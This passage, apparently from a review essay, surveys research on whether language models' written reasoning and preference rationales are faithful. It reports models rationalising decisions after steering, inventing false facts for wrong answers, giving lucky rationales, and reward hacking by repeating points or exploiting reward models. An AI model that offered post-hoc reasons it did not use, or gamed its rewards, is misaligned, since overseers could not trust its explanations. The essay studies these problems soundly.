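Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to use an external tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Altering the activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. In a similar experiment, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed models toward wrong answers. Some models invented false facts to support the answer, while others gave true facts that didn't imply it. This resembles choice blindness, in that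 someone else changed the choice and the model then gave reasons for the new one.

### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one of the two correct answers is yes.

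Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time with the explanation that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent, because the first depends on comparing places on different continents. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

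The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten attempts at each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and if the errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
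| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might instead make a model recall different facts, which then lead it to different answers. As evidence against this, they found that they could partly detect the lean toward yes or no inside the model before it began to reason.

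A low rate on this test is modest reassurance, because the test detects only contradictions. A model that always predicted the shorter reply would make the same prediction for Dana's two replies in either order, so it would pass no matter what explanation it wrote.

### Omissions and easy questions

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. Yet in many settings, replacing a failed explanation with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so those models were using the text. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the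 text, by leading the model to write different reasoning.

If omission is partly a matter of chance, more attempts should produce an explanation that mentions the hint. This happened when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favored an answer. One model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was a black square or a line of metadata. The objection therefore seems to hold for only some hints. Even then, it is little help to a developer who keeps one rationale per choice, since the mention may be in an attempt that wasn't kept.

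Another objection concerns the tests that alter the text. Lanham and colleagues used a shortcut to compare unfaithfulness in models of different sizes, counting how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A weak model may give the same answer simply because it tends to pick one letter, so Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for this by shuffling the options. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74). Models that were good at a task seemed unfaithful on it, perhaps only because they could do it without writing out any reasoning.

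If a question is easy for a model, cutting the text doesn't change the answer, but the text may still correctly describe how the model reached it. A model might immediately choose Reply A because it needs only common supplies, and then write the cupboard rationale. That explanation would be faithful to the model but fail Lanham's test. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful. Failing the test therefore removes one reason to trust an explanation but doesn't show that it is false.

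### Using the explanation to predict the model

A more direct approach is to see whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

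(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

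In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows the increase in exactly correct predictions when GPT-5-mini also saw an explanation.

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
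|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own explanation, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts of the passage, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

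Explanations written after the answer did much worse than reasoning written before it. They also did worse than a bare template pointing to one sentence, so fluency evidently didn't help much. This is a concern for anyone who asks a model to justify a choice it already knows.

However, these gains don't all come from information about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by substituting an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, out of roughly 30 to 36. The difference was consistent across all five families of models, which is good evidence that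 models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the score didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation, so a model's explanation of itself, like its explanation of a person, can predict a choice without being faithful.

### What training on outcomes does

Outcome-only training rewards only the final prediction, so it could make a model rely more on its reasoning or learn to do without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much the model depended on its reasoning by cutting that reasoning off at every token and recording how much the probability of the final answer changed. Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended near zero on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than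 50 percentage points. Where dependence ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning had not been needed.

*RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell as models that handle images were trained for accuracy.

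Some evidence supports the other side. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Anthropic's study found that outcome-based training made models more faithful at first, but that the improvement then leveled off. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scored how necessary the written steps were on grade-school mathematics, with 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but the support for this is weak because developers don't fully disclose their training and the paper classified at least one model by how it behaved.

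These studies measure different things, and a model could come to mention more hints while depending less on its reasoning. Still, much of the disagreement makes sense if training strengthens reasoning only where the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may or may not need reasoning to predict preferences. The small Llama model discussed earlier was barely better than chance at matching preference labels until it reasoned in writing, so the text probably helped, although part of the gain came from voting. A stronger model that can recognize the popular reply immediately has less need for useful written reasoning.

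Developers can also reward faithfulness directly, with mixed results. Yu and colleagues added their measures to the reward, and the model's reasoning then had more effect on its answers, with no loss of accuracy. Training on a few good worked examples beforehand also helped. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), a similar reward made no measurable difference. A model could earn that reward if its answers depended on having some reasoning text, whatever the text contained. Results also varied more between runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards, so small differences between training methods may be noise.

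Outsiders can't easily tell whether a leading model's explanation drives its prediction. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported some tests, but they used different methods.

Even if a model passed all of these tests, they would show only how it predicts people's choices. The tests use no facts about how people choose, so the results would be the same if Dana had picked Reply B.

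## Right preference, wrong reasons in reward models

To check whether a rationale that predicted people's choice gives their actual reasons, researchers need a record of those reasons. Most preference datasets have none. HelpSteer3, which Nvidia released in 2025, is an exception, and three studies from early 2026 used it to measure how often a model predicts the preferred answer but gives different reasons from the annotators.

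To build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 annotators compare over 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Three to five people worked independently on each pair. Each rated how much better one answer was than the other and justified the rating in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three ratings per pair that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely.

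Unlike Dana, these annotators judged answers to other people's questions, under guidelines that asked them, for instance, to check whether code had enough comments. Their reasons should mostly concern the two answers, which a model can also read, rather than what somebody has in the kitchen. So explaining their choices is an easier test than explaining Dana's would be.

### How often the reasons differ

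Wang, Wang and colleagues, who gave the French Revolution example, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with the human critiques. When a model picked the preferred answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of the reward model RM-R1. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. One would expect this difference, because a model judging a pair has only two answers to guess between.

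The percentages are shares of the correct predictions, not of all cases. Parts of the paper are ambiguous about this, but the introduction refers to "correct preference predictions", and the quantity appears in a later section as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the probability of a flawed critique given a correct label. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched about 82% of the HelpSteer3 labels, so correct labels with flawed critiques made up about 21% of all its judgments.

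The comparison uses only *key arguments*, those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. Precision is the share of the model's key arguments that the annotators also gave, recall is the share of the annotators' key arguments that the model gave, and the two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To test the method, the researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of these labels when it could compare the critiques with human ones, but with only 36 when it could not. GPT-5 mini agreed with 42 when it had the human critiques and 24 when it did not, about the rate expected by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models could not reliably spot a bad rationale without a human critique for comparison.

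Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call a right label with a wrong rationale *spurious correctness*. They score each rationale against a *reference rationale*, a text that is supposed to contain the true grounds for the preference:

spurious correctness = (cases with the right label and a rationale that fails to match) / (cases with the right label)

On HelpSteer3, the rate was 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 40.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialized reward model. More capable models generally had lower rates. Extended reasoning usually lowered the rate too, though it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 29.5%. The newest models in the table are about a year old, so today's leading models may well do better.

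Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. Its rate was 26.1% in one and 12.4% in the other, although both calculated it as a share of correct predictions. The studies used different judges, references and matching rules, which evidently matter a lot, so neither number can be taken as the definitive share of lucky rationales.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasons with human annotators' reasons point by point. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each of 1,000 pairs into three to seven separate points. The model under test listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched each human point with at most one of them, scoring the match from 0 to 1. The matching was one-to-one, so a single vague reason couldn't earn credit for several points. The paper's measure, *rationale consistency*, is the total score divided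 by the number of human points.

In their main example, a user asked for ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred Response B, and their comments came down to four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

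OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both predicted B. The reasons o3 gave included three of the four points, all but the hashtags, and it scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters", apparently without checking any lengths, and scored 0%.

That is a real difference in care. But the last of the four points is a fault in the answer the annotators preferred, so it can't be why they preferred it. The score measures how much of the annotators' criticism a model reproduces, and that criticism only partly overlaps with their reasons for choosing.

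The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how well one annotator would match the other two. The maximum possible score is also below 1 for some pairs, since five reasons can cover at most five of seven points.

### What training on the label does to the reasons

Two of the studies trained some reward models with a reward for the right label alone and others with a reward that also depended on the reasons. The table shows the effect on the reasons. Higher rationale consistency and lower spurious correctness are better.

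| Model and test | Before training | Label only | Label and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Lai and colleagues: spurious correctness, 14B model, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues: spurious correctness, 8B model, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |

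Training on labels alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows. The 8B model hardly changed. On two other datasets, its rate rose by only one or two percentage points, while the 14B model's rose by about nine on each. So the damage is common but not inevitable. Developers still train this way. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), for example, rewards its model only for agreeing with the human label.

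Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their model that earned nearly identical rewards for their predictions throughout training, so a developer could not have spotted a problem from accuracy. But the version trained with labels alone increasingly gave reasons that took little effort to write. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers suspect that the model often picked a winner first and praised it afterward. This is plausible, but they would need tests like those in the previous section to establish it.

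When the reward also covered the reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers prepared the human comments. The annotators did praise answers, for instance by calling one "concise", but the researchers told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors, so it removed the praise. The trained model almost never praises anything, so its reasons resemble the edited comments more than the original ones.

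### Equal accuracy, opposite effects

Bad reasons can matter even to a developer who has no interest in why people choose. Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B predicted almost the same share of HelpSteer3 labels, 74.7% and 74.1%, although their rates of spurious correctness were 59% and 40%. They then trained the same small chatbot with each as the reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

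They attribute this to the chatbot learning to exploit whatever the reward model based its scores on. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists higher. It will predict people's choices well as long as the better answers tend to have bullets. But a chatbot in training can add bullets to a bad answer, which raises the reward without improving the answer.

Reward models that write no rationale can have similar weaknesses, which are harder to see. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one such model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. Averaged over four test sets, 66.5% of its picks were correct. When they showed it the solutions without the question, 66.1% were correct.

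But RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, so the quality of their reasons may not explain their opposite results. Lai and colleagues offer broader evidence. Across their reward models, the chatbot's final performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 cases in which both the label and the rationale were right, but at only 0.37 with label accuracy. That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six Qwen-based reward models whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations come to 0.90 and 0.81, respectively.

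Individual comparisons are also mixed. Training the 14B reward model on labels alone raised its spurious correctness by seven points, yet the chatbot trained with it scored slightly higher, 59.4 instead of 59.1. But the reward models trained on both labels and reasons produced the best chatbots at both sizes, with average scores of 59.7 and 61.7.

So better reasons probably do improve training. But a chatbot improves when its reward model detects real faults, whether or not the annotators noticed them. These results are therefore evidence that the rationales contain justifying reasons, but much weaker evidence that those reasons motivated anyone's choice.

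### References from a model that knew the label

HelpSteer3 has comments by the people who chose, but two of the datasets in *R-Align*, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, have only labels, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the references. They gave it the question, both answers and the label, and asked it to explain why the labeled answer was better. If it found no important difference, it was to "explain how minor factors (tone, brevity, formatting) justify the GT label", where GT means ground truth.

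These references are outcome-conditioned rationales, like those the teacher writes in *RationalRewards*. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, each human label in PPE comes from a single person. Gemini was therefore like someone who is told that Dana picked Reply A and has to say why. Some RewardBench 2 labels come from correctness checks or AI judges, and for those there may be no person whose reasons the reference could describe.

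Gemini 3 Pro then judged every model's rationales against the references it had written itself. The judging prompt describes the reference as the work of a "human expert", which was untrue for these two datasets. It also instructs the judge to reject a rationale that gives a different reason from the reference, because a correct verdict "may be a lucky guess".

Of the models tested, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to explain people's choices best. Its rate of spurious correctness on PPE was 1.6%, compared with 6.9% for the next best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning. But it predicted only 62.7% of the choices in PPE, fewer than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

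Gemini 3 Pro may simply be good at comparing answers. It also had the lowest rate on HelpSteer3, where the substance of the references came from annotators, although there too Gemini merged the comments and did the judging. But a model that explains a choice twice, once with the label and once without, will often write much the same explanation, and the metric counts that as being right for the right reasons.

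The researchers checked the judge against people on 53 HelpSteer3 cases, and its decisions about whether a rationale matched the reference agreed well with human decisions (F1 of 0.90). This supports the judge's matching, but it can't show that a reference contains anyone's actual reason. The check also didn't cover the references that Gemini wrote from labels alone.

Training with such references could do harm. Suppose a developer rewards only rationales that reach the right label and match the reference, and applies the GRPO formula to the four rationales about Dana. If the reference is Dana's own account, the cupboard rationale gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. But a model that knew only the label might well have written that peroxide could bleach the cloth. With that reference, the color rationale gets +1.73 and the cupboard rationale, which is the true explanation,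 gets −0.58, so training makes it less likely. Rewarding the label alone gave the cupboard rationale +0.58.

### Why a mismatch may not be luck

A rationale that fails to match a reference may still be true of one annotator. Suppose three annotators compare the replies about the wine stain and all prefer Reply A, one because it is short, one because it won't bleach the cloth and one because it needs only common supplies. A rationale that gives only the supplies is faithful to the third annotator, but point-by-point matching credits it with only one of the group's three reasons. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, just below the threshold Wang, Wang and colleagues set for a match when they use the score in training. A rationale that gave only one of the other two reasons would also fall short.

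Merging comments can also remove a person's reason. In one HelpSteer3 case, a user insists that a British politician admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator wrote that Response 2 was better because it was "less subjective". GPT-5 left this out of the list as a subjective evaluation and kept three specific faults in Response 1, such as an unsupported claim that Geoffrey Howe had described himself as "mesmerized". Those faults are easier to verify, but a model that predicted the first annotator's stated reason would get no reward for it. Lai and colleagues gave Gemini a similar rule for disagreements between annotators, telling it to side with whoever pointed out an objective error over someone who cared about tone or style.

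Lai and colleagues accept that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same preference. They think this matters little in practice because the strongest models nearly all match the references, which suggests to them that the grounds for a good preference label are fairly objective. This is a reasonable argument about which answer is better but a weak one about people's reasons, because agreement can come from a shared theory, as it did in Nisbett and Bellows's study.

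The opposite error is also possible, where a lucky rationale passes because it matches an annotator's comment, but the comment leaves out what swayed the annotator. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes the predecessor of HelpSteer3, built in much the same way, reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses. But annotators may also have favored what they read last, as the stocking shoppers favored the right-hand side, and they are unlikely to give that as a reason. Studies of choice blindness found that annotators sometimes even justify an answer they didn't pick.

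Because faithful rationales can fail to match and lucky ones can match, the mismatch rate doesn't determine how many rationales are faithful. Suppose the rationales for 40% of a model's correct predictions fail to match. If 30% of faithful rationales and 90% of lucky ones fail, then 83% of the rationales are faithful. If 5% of faithful rationales and 50% of lucky ones fail, only 22% are. Researchers would have to measure both failure rates, which would require another way of knowing people's reasons.

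Many of the mismatches are surely still bad rationales. A critique that calls both accounts of the French Revolution accurate is wrong if one of them contains errors, whatever the annotators were thinking. Comparing the model's rationale with the reference is most informative when the reference identifies a checkable fault that the model missed or denied, and least informative when the two name different merits that both exist.

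### Rewarding the reasons too

The three studies propose similar remedies. Each model writes its reasons and a verdict as before, but the reward now depends on both:

| Study | Wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 0 | 1 if the rationale matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 0 | a score from 0 to 1 for how well the listed reasons match |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1, plus a bonus if the critique matches |

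In the version by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the score also depends on the order of the reasons. For each reason that matches, they calculate the share of reasons up to and including that one that match, then add these shares and divide by the number of points the annotators made. If the annotators made four points and a model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. The score therefore rewards a model for putting the annotators' points first.

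Models exploited these rewards. When Wang, Wang and colleagues scored critiques by recall alone, the model learned to write a great many of them. Later in training, it repeated identical points, so the researchers gave repetition a score of zero. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons without the label, the verdicts stopped following from the reasons. Their combined reward avoids this, but a model can also earn it by producing good reasons and a good verdict separately, so earning it doesn't show that the reasons drove the verdict.

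Also, only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs that Wang, Wang and colleagues used had human comments. For the rest, another model estimated how well a critique would have matched a human comment. The researchers warn that this approach may not carry over to people with different preferences, such as those from other regions or cultures.

The gains in accuracy are fairly consistent. Rewarding reasons raised the average score on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' models and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the other. In the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a chatbot trained with the improved reward model won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the label-only version and lost 39%. Imitating human reasons had worked less well in 2024. On HelpSteer2, a model that learned to write out annotators' justifications before its verdict scored 88.1% on a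 benchmark, compared with 90.0% for one that learned only the verdict.

It is less clear that the models learned why people choose. Rationale consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, the collection that supplied the training comments, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing, with other annotators. One would expect this gap if much of the gain came from learning what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to remark on. It could also mean that reasons for liking a story are harder to learn than reasons for rejecting faulty code. In either case, the models became better at predicting written comments, and they capture the annotators' reasons only as far as those comments do.

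An October 2026 study by Sun and colleagues suggests that copying annotators' habits is not the whole explanation. They trained small models without any reference rationales, scoring each rationale on whether the two answers support its claims, whether it covers the important differences and whether the verdict follows. They then trained the model to prefer the better of two rationales that had both reached the right verdict, which a reward for the label alone would treat as equal. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The match with human points on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.21 to 0.26, even though the model had never trained on those points. Comparing two answers carefully apparently leads a model to find some of the same faults that careful annotators find.

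Sun and colleagues also changed an important detail in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. Their Llama model updated the relevant part of its rationale 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterward. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides. It also doesn't establish how people decide, because a language model picked out the differences that ought to matter, and the scoring gave fixed weights to general criteria, such as 40% for correctness in coding questions. A rationale that accurately described an annotator who cared mostly about clarity would have scored worse under those weights.

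## A model trained to explain choices between gambles

Annotators' comments are an imperfect record of why people preferred an answer, and for most choices there is no record at all. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a computer generate every choice from one rule. They then know the true reason for each choice and can check whether a model trained on those choices gives that rule in its explanations. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* to check their main experiment, in which they trained a language model to explain how real people choose between gambles.

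### Rewarding a model for the right percentage

The real choices came from choices13k, a large collection of problems like this one:

- Option A pays $27 for sure.
- Option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%.

The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff over many plays. For Option B, it is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92, or $31.70, so B pays more on average than the certain $27 and at worst pays $2 less. Somebody who dislikes uncertainty might still take the $27.

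For each problem, the data give the percentage of people who chose each option. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 13,102 problems and kept back 1,462 to test it. Their prompt told the model that it was a "psychological theorist" and asked it to reason step by step, then estimate what share of people would choose each option. The model wrote 12 texts per problem, and each text earned:

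reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

If 71% of people chose B, a text that predicts 70% earns a reward of 0.99, and one that predicts 40% earns 0.69. The model could also earn up to 0.5 for correct formatting, half of it for putting the prediction after the reasoning. As with other outcome rewards, the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

The first attempts, which used the standard GRPO formula, failed because the model ended up calculating the expected values of both options for every problem and then predicting 50% regardless of the result. This may have been a safe answer because 50% is the most common percentage in the data. The standard formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to problems on which all 12 texts earn nearly the same reward. The researchers fixed the failure by removing this division.

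### Good predictions with and without reasons

The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen to give the percentages directly, without reasoning. The table shows each model's mean squared error on the test problems.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training, with reasoning | 0.0694 |
| Trained with the reward, with reasoning | 0.0148 |
| Trained to predict directly, ordinary method | 0.0144 |
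| Trained to predict directly, scored only on the human percentages | 0.0155 |
| Best earlier neural network, given numbers instead of text | 0.0113 |

An error of 0.0148 means predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 26 before training. The differences among the three trained versions of Qwen are small enough to be due to chance. A model evidently doesn't have to write out reasons to predict these choices well, so any argument for the reward has to be based on the quality of the reasons.

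To see what the reasons were, Zhu and colleagues split the trained model's texts into separate points and had GPT-4.1 label the psychological effects in each. These are the six most common labels and one rare one:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Comparing average payoffs | 6,495 |
| Risk aversion | Disliking uncertain payoffs | 5,210 |
| Loss aversion | Minding losses more than equal gains | 1,676 |
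| Certainty effect | Giving extra weight to a sure thing | 1,453 |
| Risk seeking | Liking uncertain payoffs | 710 |
| Probability weighting | Treating chances as larger or smaller than they are | 470 |
| Complexity aversion | Disliking complicated options | 11 |

Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, then compared texts from before and after training, with the final predictions removed. They judged the trained model's text more reasonable 61.5% of the time. That is modestly better than chance, but such ratings measure only how plausible the reasons are.

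The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as an expert on decision-making and rate the explanations. Its ratings rose only slightly, leveled off after the first of three passes through the training problems, and dipped toward the end. The predictions kept improving after the ratings leveled off, and their error on the test problems didn't reach its lowest point until well into the third pass.

### Swapping the reasoning

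The researchers next tested whether the predictions depended on the texts. They removed the final percentages from each text, swapped the reasoning between the trained and untrained models, and had each model make a prediction from the other's reasoning.

| | Untrained model predicts | Trained model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| From its own reasoning | 0.0694 | 0.0148 |
| From the other model's reasoning | 0.0212 | 0.0695 |

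When the untrained model was given the trained model's reasoning, it gained about 88% of the improvement that training had produced. The trained model lost its whole advantage when it was given the untrained model's reasoning. Training had therefore changed what the model wrote much more than how well it could predict from a given text, and the text contained information that the predictions relied on. By the standards of the tests described earlier, this is good evidence that the model used its written reasoning to make its predictions.

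But it doesn't show which part of the text mattered. The researchers removed only the formatted percentages at the end, and the reasoning commonly included a conclusion that combined the considerations into a prediction. If a text still included a statement that a clear majority would prefer B, the other model could have used that sentence alone, without the psychology. A stricter test would change one reason at a time, for example by replacing a passage on risk aversion with one on complexity, and check whether the percentage moved.

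The researchers also took the two models that had been trained to predict choices directly, asked them for step-by-step reasoning, and gave that reasoning to the untrained model. The untrained model's error was 0.0785 with one model's reasoning and 0.0728 with the other's, no better than with its own, even though both models predicted people's choices as well as the reward-trained model did. A developer who trains an accurate predictor first and asks it for explanations afterward could easily get explanations that are just as useless for prediction.

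### Three sets of invented choices

None of this shows whether people actually choose for these reasons. The best evidence on that comes from three more training runs, in which the researchers kept the gambles but replaced the human percentages with invented ones.

| How they set the percentages | Share choosing B in the example | What the model learned to predict | What its texts said |
|---|---|---|---|
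| Everyone takes the option with the higher expected value | 100% | The invented choices, with steadily improving accuracy | Mostly expected value, with some risk aversion |
| People tend to avoid the option with more possible outcomes | 33% | The invented choices, with a reward of about 0.97 | Many reasons, with complexity rising from about 16th to 6th |
| At random | Any number | 50% every time | Gibberish in several languages |

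**Expected value.** Qwen quickly learned to concentrate on calculating and comparing expected values, which fully determined the choices in these data. This was a fairly easy test, because Qwen already made such calculations before training and only had to give them more weight and drop other considerations.

The model still mentioned risk aversion, which was the second most frequent reason on the researchers' list, though they describe the mentions as occasional. Nobody in these data gave up a higher average payoff for safety, so risk aversion can't have explained any of the choices. Some of the mentions may be harmless, because the count doesn't separate texts that rely on risk aversion from texts that bring it up and dismiss it.

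The list also includes "herd behavior" and the "bandwagon effect". These labels probably come from attempts to explain why 100% of people would choose the same option. The choices matched because the same formula had produced all of them, and no one was following anyone else. The researchers credit the model with correctly identifying "all-or-nothing thinking", but that seems generous, because the rule that produced the all-or-nothing percentages didn't involve that style of thought.

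This kind of training can preserve a false remark about cautious people because it rewards the whole explanation when the prediction is correct, as with the remark about bleach in Dana's case. Training also included a very small penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, and the original model tended to mention risk aversion.

**Complexity.** Here the share choosing A was the number of B's possible outcomes divided by the number of possible outcomes for both options combined. In the example, A has one possible outcome and B has two, so two-thirds choose A. The sizes of the prizes and their probabilities made no difference.

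A reward of 0.97 means that the model's predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. That is accurate, but less impressive than it sounds, since always answering 50% would score 0.83 on the example. The texts did change in the right direction. In one, the model wrote that Option B was "significantly more complex" and that people often avoid options with too many uncertainties. It also wrote that this "can lead to decision fatigue", a claim it made up, since the data did not include individual people and so could not show fatigue.

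Still, at the end of training, about five other reasons came up more often than the only true one. The predictions could still be accurate because the reasons often favor the same option. In the example, a person who dislikes risk, likes certainty or avoids complexity would take the $27, so any of these reasons can lead to a prediction that most people will choose A.

As with Dana's choices, we can tell the reasons apart only in cases where they predict different choices. Suppose Option A pays $0 or $50 with equal probability, and Option B pays $23, $24, $25, $26 or $27 with equal probability. Both average $25. By the complexity rule, five-sevenths of people (71%) choose A, while cautious people would choose B. If the model predicted 71% for A and wrote about caution, the explanation would contradict the prediction. If it wrote about caution and predicted B, it would lose reward, and training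 would discourage that explanation.

The ranking may make the model look worse than it was. A text can name several factors, so complexity could rank sixth and still appear in a large share of the texts. GPT-4.1 also split one idea among overlapping labels, which would lower the rank of each. In the run on human data, its list has separate entries for "simplicity preference", "simplicity bias" and "preference for simplicity". The share of texts that gave only the true rule would be a much better measure than rank.

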